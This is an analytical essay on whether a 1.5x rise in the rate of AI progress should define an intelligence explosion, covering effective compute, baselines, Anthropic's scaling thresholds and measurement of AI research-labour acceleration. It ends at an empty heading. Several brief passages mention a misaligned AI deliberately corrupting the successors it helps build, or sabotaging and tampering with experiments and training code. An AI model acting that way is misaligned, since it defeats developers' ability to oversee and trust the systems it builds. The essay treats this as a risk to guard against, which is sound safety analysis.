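# Whether a rise in the overall rate of AI progress, such as 1.5 times, can define an intelligence explosion whatever its cause

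## What speeds up when AI progress speeds up

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, the improved systems do that research better, and AI capabilities climb very quickly as a result. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells out, Good left implicit that the process repeats, with each machine building a successor that is a better designer than itself.

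Good's description identifies an explosion by its cause. It contains no number, so it isn't much help in deciding whether an explosion has begun. One candidate number comes from the comments on *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024), in which Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ranked AI systems by how much they speed up the work of an AI company's own researchers. A reader worried that this measure would miss AI that advances the field in ways no employee would. One participant in the thread then suggested counting either AI that doubles the pace of research labour or AI progress that is "overall >1.5x faster". The speed-up could be "due to AI usage, or maybe just for whatever reason".

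This definition was a quick patch to a scale of AI capability, and nobody in the thread offered it as a theory of intelligence explosions. But if "for whatever reason" is meant literally, a year of unusually fast progress meets the definition whether AI did the research, investors paid for more chips, or somebody had a very good idea. Whether the definition is sensible depends partly on what the 1.5 multiplies, which is easy to get wrong.

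### From researchers to capability

AI progress here means growth in what the best AI systems can do. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, traces this growth to two sources.

AI progress comes partly from more computing power, which lets developers train a bigger and better model with much the same methods. GPT-3, for instance, was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, but it could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 produced mostly incoherent text. A company gets more computing power by spending more money, or by buying better chips once hardware researchers have designed them.

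The other source of AI progress is software progress, which means improvements in software. Forethought defines software broadly, to include nearly everything except the chips: the model's architecture, the training algorithm, the methods for getting good data, the fine-tuning after the main training run, and the "scaffolding" of extra programs that lets a model use tools or work through a long task.

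Software progress requires both research labour and computing power. People and, increasingly, AI systems do the research labour, which includes thinking of ideas, writing code and interpreting results. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments that show which ideas work, in addition to the computing power used to train the finished model. If there is too little computing power for experiments, extra researchers end up waiting for results, a limit known in the field as a compute bottleneck.

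When an AI system writes code or runs experiments for its developer, it mainly adds to the research labour. How much this speeds up overall progress depends on all the later steps. Greenblatt says explicitly that making research labour five times faster need not make the research itself five times faster. He also leaves the design of new chips out of his measure, as a "pragmatic simplification". Labour speed-up and overall speed-up are therefore different quantities, and "2x" for labour may describe the same situation as "1.5x" for overall progress.

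### Effective compute

Improvements in chips and algorithms have no natural common unit, so measuring overall AI progress requires choosing one. The usual choice is effective compute, which expresses an algorithmic improvement as the increase in computation that would have the same effect. For example, a training method that gets the same result with a third of the computation triples effective compute.

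METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, gives a careful version of the definition. It asks how many times more computation developers would have needed to match a later, stronger model using the algorithms that existed when they built an earlier, weaker one. METR allows these hypothetical developers about three months to adapt their methods to the larger scale, presumably so that routine engineering isn't counted as a gap between old and new algorithms.

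Gains in training computation and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so if both triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. This example comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the AI company manages catastrophic risks. The policy's May 2025 version estimated that effective compute grew roughly 35x a year between 2018 and 2024, from yearly gains of 4.2x in training computation, 2.8x in the efficiency of training algorithms and 3x from improvements made after training. Anthropic called the last of these an informal estimate.

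The software factors are the least certain. A gain of 2.8x a year means efficiency doubles about every eight months. That matches the central estimate Forethought cites for language models between 2012 and 2023, which has a 95% range of five to fourteen months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates roughly 16x to 60x a year for 2023 to 2025. The figures are not fully comparable, because MIRI's includes improvements made after training and tracks how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls. Still, the bottom of MIRI's range is nearly twice 8.4x, the product of Anthropic's two software factors.

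Some progress is hard to measure as an equivalent increase in computation. Forethought separates efficiency improvements, where a new system uses less computation to do what an old one did, from capability improvements, where it does something the old one did poorly or couldn't do. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting GPT-3.5 for helpful dialogue and giving it a convenient interface, and it is hard to say how much extra computation those changes were worth. In some cases, there may be no amount of extra computation that would have achieved the same result with the old methods. This is one reason some analysts prefer to track scores on capability tests directly.

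Effective compute is different from capability. A ninefold increase in effective compute makes a model as good as it would have been with nine times the computation and no new ideas, but not nine times as good at any particular task.

### What the 1.5 multiplies

The overall speed-up is the rate of AI progress divided by a baseline rate. At a speed-up of 1.5x, one year brings as much progress as a year and a half at the baseline rate. Anthropic defines its threshold of "double the rate of progress" the same way, as two years of baseline progress in one year.

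Suppose that at the baseline rate effective compute grows by a factor G each year. After two years it has grown by G × G, and after k years by G to the power k. If the field now gets through k baseline years of progress in a single year, its new yearly growth factor is therefore

G^k

With Anthropic's illustrative baseline of 9x a year, a 1.5x speed-up gives 9^1.5 = 27x a year and a 2x speed-up gives 9^2 = 81x.

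Effective compute compounds, so a speed-up shortens the time each round of compounding takes. A 1.5x speed-up therefore turns growth of 9x a year into 27x a year, since 9 to the power 1.5 is 27. Multiplying the growth factor by 1.5 would give only 13.5x a year, a speed-up of about 1.18x. Even doubling it to 18x a year is a speed-up of only about 1.3x. The speed-up is the ratio of the logarithms of the two yearly growth factors: log 27 / log 9 = 1.5.

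| Overall speed-up | Time for one baseline year of progress | Yearly growth from a 9x baseline | Yearly growth from a 35x baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 12 months | 9x | 35x |
| 1.5x | 8 months | 27x | about 207x |
| 2x | 6 months | 81x | about 1,225x |
| 3x | 4 months | 729x | about 43,000x |

The bottom row matches a scenario METR describes, in which a year's worth of 2018–2024 progress happens every four months. Anthropic used the 2x row in its 2025 policy and rounded the result to about 1,000x.

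The two right-hand columns differ enormously, but a speed-up can still mean something even if the true value of G is unsettled. If a method of measurement exaggerates the logarithm of growth by the same proportion in both periods, the error cancels when we divide one rate by the other. The ratio becomes unreliable when the two periods are measured differently, or when the nature of progress changes and the same measure captures more of it in one period than in the other.

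The 9x example also shows that the same speed-up can have different causes. Training computation and algorithms each contribute 3x a year. If AI researchers double the pace of software progress, algorithms improve by 9x a year instead of 3x, and the total becomes 3 × 9 = 27x. If the company finds the money to increase its training computation by 9x a year while its researchers carry on as before, the total is also 9 × 3 = 27x. Both are speed-ups of 1.5x, but only the first resembles what Good had in mind.

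### Faster than what?

A speed-up also needs a baseline, and the comment that proposed the 1.5x test doesn't specify one. Two obvious candidates are the rate recorded in some earlier period (a historical baseline) and the rate there would be now if AI did not help with the research (a counterfactual baseline).

The speed-up measured against the historical baseline can differ greatly from the one measured against the counterfactual baseline. Suppose the same field is growing at 9x a year, with 3x from training computation and 3x from software. A few years later, chips are scarce and training computation has stopped growing, but AI systems do much of the research and have doubled the pace of software progress, from 3x to 9x a year. Total growth is still 1 × 9 = 9x a year, so the speed-up against the historical baseline is 1x, which means no speed-up. Without AI's help, the field would be growing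 at 1 × 3 = 3x a year. Since 9 is 3 squared, the speed-up against the counterfactual baseline is 2x.

The spending boom from the previous example gives the reverse result. Growth rises from 9x to 27x a year with no help from AI, so the speedup is 1.5x against the historical baseline and 1x against the counterfactual one.

Anthropic faced the first of these cases when it revised its policy in July 2026. People had asked whether its threshold would be crossed if progress were flat or slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools. Anthropic decided that it would not, because whatever was slowing progress might continue to offset the help from AI. The current wording requires progress to be both twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.

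METR's scenario uses a historical baseline, 2018 to 2024. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from the research group Epoch AI, also uses a historical baseline. It compares recent results with a single straight trend fitted to data from 2023 onward, and finds strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures. The speed-up apparently came from the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The finding holds whether or not AI systems helped invent these models. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* instead uses a baseline without AI help. It first estimates how long each step to a more capable AI would take with only humans working on software, and then how much AI help would shorten it.

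Researchers can observe a historical rate, but the speedup they find depends on which years they compare against, and a period of heavy investment sets a high baseline. They have to estimate the counterfactual rate, and this gets harder as AI becomes a normal part of how companies build models.

The 1.5x proposal, however, more or less has to use a historical baseline, because it counts a speedup "for whatever reason". A counterfactual baseline compares actual progress with progress in a world where AI gives no help, so it would measure only the speedup that AI causes.

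### Four ways to draw the line

People have used four different points to mark the start of an intelligence explosion, or of the period leading into one.

Under the overall-rate position, AI progress counts as an intelligence explosion if it runs at some multiple of its earlier rate, such as 1.5x, whatever the cause. The forum comment, read literally, states this position.

The research-labour position concerns an input to AI progress, namely how much AI multiplies or replaces the work of human researchers, regardless of how that work affects the overall rate.

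A third position requires both a large rise in the rate of AI progress and a plausible case that the automation of research is substantially responsible for it. Anthropic uses this as one of two alternative tests in its current policy.

The self-sustaining position holds that no fixed multiple is enough, because in an explosion each gain in capability brings the next one sooner. A field that moves from 9x to 27x a year and then stays at 27x has sped up only once. This position is closest to Good's view and to Forethought's description of "very rapid and accelerating AI progress".

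## The case for counting the overall rate, whatever the cause

The best argument for the 1.5x test comes from the conversation that produced it. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt defined labour acceleration by comparing AI help with faster employees. If the help is worth as much to a company as having its employees work twice as fast, the labour acceleration is 2x. The baseline is a company with only the AI systems that were public in January 2023. Anyone applying the definition must therefore imagine how the staff would perform without newer AI.

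### How the forum arrived at 1.5x

A reader doubted that this question has a sensible answer for reasoning models, because developers train these models partly with the help of other AI systems, which generate training data and grade the model's attempts. The reader imagined a company with the same budget and employees who thought twice as fast, but with no earlier AI to do this work. It is unclear whether the company could build an equally good reasoning model. The whole method might fail, and the company would then have to use one that worked much less well.

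In that case GPT-4.1, or whichever older model helped to train the first reasoning models, was already worth more than doubling the speed of the staff. The reader found this hard to reconcile with the intuition behind Greenblatt's scale, and thought the definition should probably change. People thinking at double speed still can't mark millions of answers by hand. The staff speed needed to replace an AI grader might be absurdly high, and it would be a very poor measure of how good the grader is at research.

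Greenblatt answered by narrowing the definition to AI help with work that employees might do, or would typically do. Otherwise the measure would include reinforcement learning itself, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes, because the model being trained is also an AI producing data. He admitted that the narrower wording was less precise. Another suggestion in the thread was to count only research engineering, where researchers could in principle measure AI's effect with uplift trials, which compare how fast people work with and without AI. That would be simpler in the short term but less meaningful later.

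The reader then pointed out that the narrower definition could fail in the opposite direction. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are tasks where a computer can check whether the model has succeeded. An AI could be only moderately useful for the jobs employees normally do, and so score below 2x, but be superb at mass-producing new environments. Those environments might be so valuable for training that the AI sets off a rapid intelligence explosion. The labour measure would give no warning, because no company ever had its employees produce environments on that scale. The reader thought this unlikely in the short term and was content with the imprecise definition for now.

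This counterexample prompted the suggestion to add a 1.5x test for overall progress as an alternative to the 2x labour test. Greenblatt guesses that even a 3x labour acceleration would speed up overall progress by only about 1.6x. AI that helps with ordinary staff work would therefore normally pass the 2x labour test well before the 1.5x overall test. The overall test is useful when AI helps in a way that the labour test doesn't count.

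A good reason to track the overall rate is that it captures faster progress without requiring anyone to guess the cause in advance. Defining an explosion by a particular kind of AI contribution does require such a guess, and reasoning models have already made one look dated. If mass-produced environments make models improve much faster, the overall rate will reflect that, as it will the effect of any method nobody has thought of yet.

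Labour measures can also exaggerate the speed-up from AI. METR (2026) gives several reasons why the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produce with AI could mislead. AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job. Researchers may be getting a speed-up above 20x on low-stakes programs that nobody would have bothered to write before, and that are worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. At 5%, twenty times as much code is worth about as much as the original amount. Researchers may also be writing code of no research value because it is fun to have an AI write it. None of this would inflate the overall rate of progress, since useless code doesn't make the next model better.

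The overall rate is also easier to agree on than its cause. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, Newman, Khan and colleagues write that some observers see the use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is on its way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. These two camps could agree that this year's best model beats last year's by a wider margin than usual, even if they never agree on how much of the research AI is doing.

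### Less time to react

The case so far is that the overall rate captures AI contributions that other measures miss. A more ambitious argument is that speed matters in its own right, because testing a model, working out how to supervise it and passing a law all take time. Suppose a legislature needs three years to pass a law on AI. At an overall speed-up of 1.5x, the field will have made 4.5 years of progress at the baseline rate by the time the law passes. The legislators have the same problem whether the extra progress came from AI researchers, human researchers or more chips.

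Anthropic's testing rules are an example of how this might work in practice. Under the March 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic gave a model a full safety assessment if tests in risky domains showed a gain worth at least 4x in effective compute since the last full assessment, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic had lengthened that interval from three months in October 2024, after finding that the shorter schedule made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

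Anthropic's estimates for growth in training computation and training algorithms combine to nearly 12x a year. This excludes improvements made after training, because the testing rule tracked those by the calendar. At that rate, effective compute grows fourfold in just under seven months, which is how often the 4x rule would require an assessment. A 1.5x speed-up would shorten the interval to about four and a half months, and a 2x speed-up would shorten it to less than three and a half, close to the three-month schedule that Anthropic had abandoned as too hurried.

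The testers might speed up too. A company with much more money could hire more of them, and AI that does research on capabilities might also run safety tests. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics partly because existing data may not reveal whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, or whether oversight of AI research can keep pace with the research. A 1.5x speed-up therefore means that safety work will fall behind unless it also speeds up, though it doesn't prove that safety work is falling behind.

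### Thresholds that ignored the cause

Anthropic has tried counting only the rate. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research into two levels. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was based on labour, and a model would reach it once it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. The higher level, AI R&D-5, was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

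Anthropic then defined what would count as dramatic. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if the company observed or projected that, within one year, the effective training compute of the world's most capable model would grow by as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. This meant growth of roughly 1,000x in a year, whereas a 1.5x threshold would have required about 200x.

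Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to have, at minimum, security good enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic also expected to have to argue that it had identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels.

The ability's name includes the word "cause", but its test specifies only a rate of progress. The fast progress doesn't have to happen at Anthropic, since the test concerns the most capable model in the world. Read literally, this means Anthropic's model could count as having the "ability to cause" an acceleration that came entirely from a rival's increased spending.

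In practice, Anthropic was less neutral about causes than this wording suggests. It would rule out both AI R&D thresholds if a model could not yet perform a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. This test makes sense if the worry is AI doing research, because a model that can't do those tasks is unlikely to be doubling the speed of the field. But it can't rule out a doubling in the rate of progress, which could happen for other reasons even if the model failed every task. Anthropic had defined the threshold as a rate but tested for a particular cause, and its 2026 wording includes the cause in the threshold itself.

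*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) proposes minimum thresholds that apply to every leading AI company and that outsiders can audit. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, it tries to estimate the expected harm. For automated AI research, it uses the observed rate of progress instead, because such research has no single route to harm and could make many other risks worse. The procedure is to quantify AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. The paper concludes that a threshold of this kind covers the language that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already use.

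The biggest advantage of a cause-neutral threshold is probably that it is easier to audit. Anterola and colleagues complain that companies often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for third parties to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. An auditor who wanted to know how much of a company's progress was due to AI would need access to its staff, code and experiments, and would still have to estimate how much progress it would have made without AI. An auditor who only wanted to know whether progress had departed from its trend would mainly need comparable measurements of successive models.

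An older precedent is the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, which defines a "slow takeoff" by the growth of the world economy. A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. It is slow, on Christiano's definition, if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

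Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be much faster than the growth economists are used to. At 3% a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The takeoff is called slow because several years of growth at around 19% would come before a year of growth at 100%.

This definition has no clause about what AI contributed. If output doubled in four years because of cheap fusion power, that would count as a four-year doubling. Effective compute can be described the same way. At 35x a year, it doubles roughly every ten weeks, and a 1.5x speed-up would shorten that to just under seven.

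Christiano's definition isn't quite a precedent for the 1.5x test, though. It sorts takeoffs into slow and fast by the order of two events, and doesn't define when an intelligence explosion starts. World output also lags behind AI progress. A company could run an extremely capable model in its data centre for months before any sign of it appeared in economic statistics, and nobody can confirm a four-year doubling until it is over. This delay is fine for a forecaster who wants to know which kind of future to expect, but the definition is not much use to a company deciding whether to improve its security next month.

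Anthropic tried to avoid this delay by including projected growth in AI R&D-5. But projecting next year's growth generally requires some idea of why this year's was fast. If the reason is money, you look at budgets and chip orders. If AI is doing the research, you ask how much better the next AI researcher will be. A threshold based on projected growth can therefore be early, but it usually has to take account of the cause, which a later threshold based on past growth can ignore completely.

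### What if it's only money?

The main objection to the 1.5x test is that higher spending could trigger it without any help from AI. I. J. Good was thinking of machines that design better machines. If investors pay for more computing power, and the same human researchers use it to train bigger models by the same methods, it seems perverse to call the result an intelligence explosion.

A defender can start by pointing out how hard it would be to reach a 1.5x speed-up through more computation alone. On Anthropic's 2025 figures, training computation would have to grow by about 25x a year instead of 4.2x. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes even the existing pace of investment as potentially unsustainable. In this pilot survey, eight experts in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in general forecasting tournaments,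 estimated the chance that effective compute would grow at three times its 2018–2024 pace over some two-year period before 2029. The question, like AI R&D-5, specified no cause.

The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. Both groups thought physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate significantly, and that improvements made after training were the most likely to speed up. A survey of eighteen people can't settle the matter, and 3x is a much larger speed-up than 1.5x. Still, the survey gives some reason to think that a very large overall speed-up would probably involve more than money.

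A good human idea is a more likely source of false alarms. One example is the acceleration that Epoch AI links to reasoning models. If it was as large as 1.5x, then under this definition an intelligence explosion began when reasoning models arrived, which looks like a mistake. A defender might answer that it's less of a mistake than it looks, because developers had used other AIs to train those models, and the participants in the forum thread could not agree on a clear way to decide how much of that help should count as research.

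The more important reply is that fast progress is hazardous whatever its cause. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several dangers of AI improving AI, and most of them follow from speed alone, so a spending boom that produced the same speed could bring them too. Capabilities may outpace safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. If each new model is a bigger jump, society loses the chance to learn from the harm done by models of intermediate ability. A rival a few months behind the leader will also be further behind in capability, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

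But the paper also describes a danger that a spending boom would not bring. A single misaligned AI that helps to build its successors could deliberately corrupt all of them. Newman and colleagues similarly report a worry that full automation would make it harder for people to understand and control AI. Humans who still do the research, however quickly, presumably understand the resulting model better than humans who receive a finished one from an AI.

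Some of the safeguards attached to AI R&D-5 likewise depend on the cause of the speedup, while others don't. Protection against theft is sensible for any model that is far ahead of others, because it is worth stealing whoever wrote its training code. An argument about misaligned goals has to cover much more if AI systems wrote that code, because the company then has to show that they didn't tamper with it. With an alarm set at 1.5x, the company would know to hurry, but it would still have to find the cause before it knew what to check.

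The survey also complicates the reply in another way. METR asked the same forecasters about extreme events, such as global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold acceleration. The relative increases were similar, but the superforecasters' estimates rose very little in absolute terms because they had started below 0.5% on every outcome, while the experts had started above 18%.

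The experts' explanations show that they generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, and expected that to cause the upheaval. Their answers therefore may not support the view that speed is dangerous from any source, even though the question named none. They might have drawn a different conclusion if METR had told them that the acceleration came entirely from a construction boom in data centres.

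The argument from time is also hard to use as a defense of 1.5x in particular. If the danger is that progress outruns slow institutions, the absolute speed of progress matters, and a multiple of some earlier rate measures that only indirectly. A field that had always moved dangerously fast would never reach 1.5x if its pace stayed constant, while a slow field could reach it and still be easy to regulate. The argument better supports an absolute limit, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions speed limits on the increase in capability per month as one possible restriction.

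The argument also lacks a reason for setting the threshold at 1.5x. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, a speed-up of more than 10x. Courts, parliaments and safety researchers would probably struggle with that. At 1.5x, a decade would bring fifteen years of progress, which would be uncomfortable but not obviously more than they could handle. A low threshold might still be wise, because people need warning before progress gets much faster. But whether it will get much faster depends heavily on the cause. A spending boom needs ever more money to continue, while Forethought thinks AI that fully automates its own development might produce dramatically better AI within months on a fixed supply of computing power.

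So the reply justifies using the 1.5x test as an alarm. A company or a government could reasonably promise to test more often and tighten security whenever progress reaches that speed, without first agreeing on what caused the speedup. But the reply doesn't show that every such speedup is an intelligence explosion. The defender would still have to show that the term refers only to speed, and the hazards that depend on AI building its own successors are a strong reason to think it means something more.

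## The case for counting how much research labour AI speeds up or replaces

If an intelligence explosion has to involve AI building its own successors, it is natural to measure how much of that work AI does. One way is to estimate how much AI speeds up a company's researchers, as Greenblatt does in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. Another is to ask whether the company could manage without its researchers.

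### What a labour acceleration of 4x means

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt frames his comparison with faster employees as a choice. At a labour acceleration of 4x, a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up for technical staff who work four times as fast. The extra speed would apply to meetings, thinking and writing as well as to code.

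Making staff faster by some multiple helps more than increasing their number by the same multiple, because a larger team has to divide up the work and its members have to wait for one another. Greenblatt therefore holds that an AI as useful as quadrupling the headcount gives much less than a 4x labour acceleration. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model of AI research, the speed multiplier for coding is roughly the square root of the headcount multiplier, so having nine times as many coders helps about as much as having coders who work three times faster.

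The definition also limits what a company can spend on running its AI assistants to the amount it pays in salaries, so a company with a $500 million payroll gets $500 million of AI use. Without some limit, a system could score highly by solving problems at a cost nobody would pay.

Greenblatt's definition allows a reasonable time, such as six months, for people to learn to use the AI and adopt it widely. In that time, the developers may not fine-tune the model further or find better ways to draw out its abilities. Companies now tend to replace their best model within six months, so the acceleration they get from a model is probably lower than the definition implies.

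Greenblatt leaves out research on better chips partly because it takes longer to produce results than research on software. An AI that was useful only for designing chips would therefore have a labour acceleration of about 1x, however good the chips it designed.

### From junior engineers to top experts

Greenblatt named levels of AI by how much they accelerate labour, so a "3x AI" accelerates it threefold. He also guessed what the levels would be like to work with, and put question marks after his guesses about task length.

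| Level | Rough human equivalent | Task length, in human working time |
|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | An engineer in the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires, but faster and much more knowledgeable | 4 hours |
| 10x AI | A median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic, with the same advantages | 2 days |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | A top expert in virtually every field | Over a year |

An AI reaches the last of these levels if it beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work that people can do remotely, works at least twice as fast and costs at most five times as much. The experts, like the staff in the labour comparison, may use only AI that was available in January 2023. Otherwise an expert could match the AI by passing every question to it, and no AI could qualify.

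Greenblatt originally required the AI to be half the price of the expert. He dropped this when he realised that, once such systems existed, wages would fall and computing prices would rise until employers hardly cared which they hired. He guesses that labour acceleration at this level might exceed 30x, but is very uncertain about the figure. He also thinks the measure becomes less useful once human researchers are obsolete.

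The human equivalents seem to have been set too low. One commenter thought that OpenAI's o3 model already felt about as smart as a Google junior hire at the 60th percentile, well above the description of a 3x AI. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guessed that by April 2026 Anthropic's best internal model could match a typical company engineer on tasks of about five hours. That is longer than the four hours he had tentatively given for a 3x AI, but he estimated the speed-up in research engineering at only about 1.6x.

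This is more of a problem for the descriptions than for the definition, but it suggests that you can't infer a model's labour acceleration from how clever it seems or the length of the tasks it can do.

### Leaving out the outside factors

Greenblatt considered using the overall rate of AI progress and rejected it. He wanted a scale for discussing misalignment, the risk that an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend, so he wanted it to describe what a model can do. The overall rate also depends on how fast the supply of chips is growing, how much of AI progress comes from those chips, and how much a shortage of computing power slows experiments. People disagree about all of these, so two people could agree exactly on how good a model is at research and still expect very different overall speed-ups.

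Suppose two companies use the same model. Researchers at one can test an idea the same afternoon, while researchers at the other wait a week for a free machine. The first company will progress faster, but safety teams at both face the same question of whether the model could sabotage an experiment.

Counting only software progress would exclude growth in training computation from the figure, but it would still include delays in running experiments, which Greenblatt saw little benefit in including.

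Outside factors still affect his own measure to some extent, as he admits. If the price of computing halves, a budget equal to salaries buys twice as much AI help, and the labour acceleration may rise even though the model hasn't changed. This is still a smaller problem than having to agree on how the whole chip industry will develop.

Some forecasters also prefer labour measures to the main alternative, the time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one assumption about how time horizons grow can move the AI Futures Model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Its author suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle which assumption is right, and that even rough estimates of how much AI helps would narrow the forecast more. One of the people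 behind the AI Futures Model also thinks the speed-up in coding would be a much better trend to extrapolate, "if only we had the data".

This is a good case for grading models by labour acceleration, but a weaker one for defining an intelligence explosion that way. People who ask whether an explosion has begun want to know whether AI is improving much faster, and a shortage of computing power may prevent that. A company could have a 10x AI but so few chips that its next model was barely better than the last. The labour measure would be accurate for the AI, but it would be odd to call the result an explosion.

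### Work that nobody used to do

The forum thread's example of an AI that mass-produces training environments raised the problem of work that employees never did. A milder version of this problem arises whenever a researcher uses AI for a job that wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. To deal with it, METR (2026) distinguishes the time AI saves on the tasks people did before they had it, the time it saves on the tasks they choose now, and the increase in the value of their work.

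A researcher might spend 30 hours a week planning experiments, where AI doesn't help her, and 10 hours coding, where it makes her five times faster. With AI, the same work takes 32 hours instead of 40, a speed-up of 1.25x. She spends the 8 hours she saves on an interactive dashboard that would have taken her 80 hours without AI. All her work that week would have taken 120 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3x. But the dashboard is only a convenience, worth about as much to her as 12 hours of ordinary work, so the value of her week rises from 40 hours' worth to 52, or 1.3x.

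The gain in value will always lie between the other two figures. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) set out this ordering with a simple economic model in *Formal Uplift*. She could have used the spare time for more of her old work, so AI is worth at least 1.25x to her. If she could work three times faster without AI, she could do everything on the new list, so AI is worth at most 3x. Cunningham and Whitfill call jobs like the dashboard, where the time saved greatly exceeds the value gained, "Cadillac tasks".

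Greenblatt's definition concerns value, so the right answer for this researcher is 1.3x. People asked about AI tend to think about how long their current work would take without it. Greenblatt estimates that engineers at the leading companies might have answered 3x to 20x to this question in April 2026, when the real speed-up was about 1.6x.

The imagined comparison therefore still works for a good deal of new work, provided people compare the value of the work rather than the hours. It fails when no increase in human speed would make up for losing the AI. Greenblatt avoids these cases by counting only ordinary staff work, but this leaves out contributions like the training environments. The comparison works best while AI is doing something like a colleague's job.

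### Can anyone measure it?

Greenblatt's fallback of counting only research engineering depends on uplift trials. METR has run such trials on experienced open-source developers, who are a slightly different group from research engineers but do similar work. The developers list the tasks they plan to do, METR randomly decides whether they may use AI for each one, and the developers record how long each task takes.

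In METR's first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the following February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial, and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included no effect.

METR considers these results unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One developer completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had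 taken.

As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it, so trials comparing work with and without AI become less reliable as the acceleration grows. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay or fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the jobs where AI helps most, but the trials would no longer measure how AI changes what people choose to do.

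METR (2026) also tried a cheaper method, using 5,305 transcripts of its staff working with the coding agent Claude Code. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, but they cover only tasks where staff had chosen to use the agent. The transcripts can't show how much the rest of their work sped up, or whether all of those tasks were worth doing.

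The remaining option is to ask people. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them 3x faster. When METR asked in three different ways about the value of their work, the medians were lower, between 1.4x and 2x. One of these questions asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them. METR expected this question to give higher numbers than one about time, because extra copies are less useful than extra speed, but it didn't clearly do so. Respondents may not have made the distinction between speed and headcount that Greenblatt's definition depends on.

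Other reasons for caution are that only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and that developers in the early 2025 trial overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who presumably knew about that overestimate, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a productivity gain of about 4x, based on a staff survey. Greenblatt's best guess for the labour acceleration at the company was about 1.55x. He wrote that if he came to believe the true figure was 4x, he would expect coding to be fully automated in about 1.3 years instead of four. By July, a METR researcher had inferred a figure of more than 2x from the amount of code Anthropic was producing, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

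The forum thread's labour test had a threshold of 2x. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had either passed it comfortably or not reached it, depending on whose estimate you used and what they meant by productivity. Greenblatt thinks a better survey, limited to employees who understand the different definitions, could narrow the gap between estimates. METR would prefer to ask managers or people who study productivity. Either approach would probably improve on the existing figures, but nobody has yet measured productivity precisely enough to apply a 2x threshold.

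### Replacing the researchers

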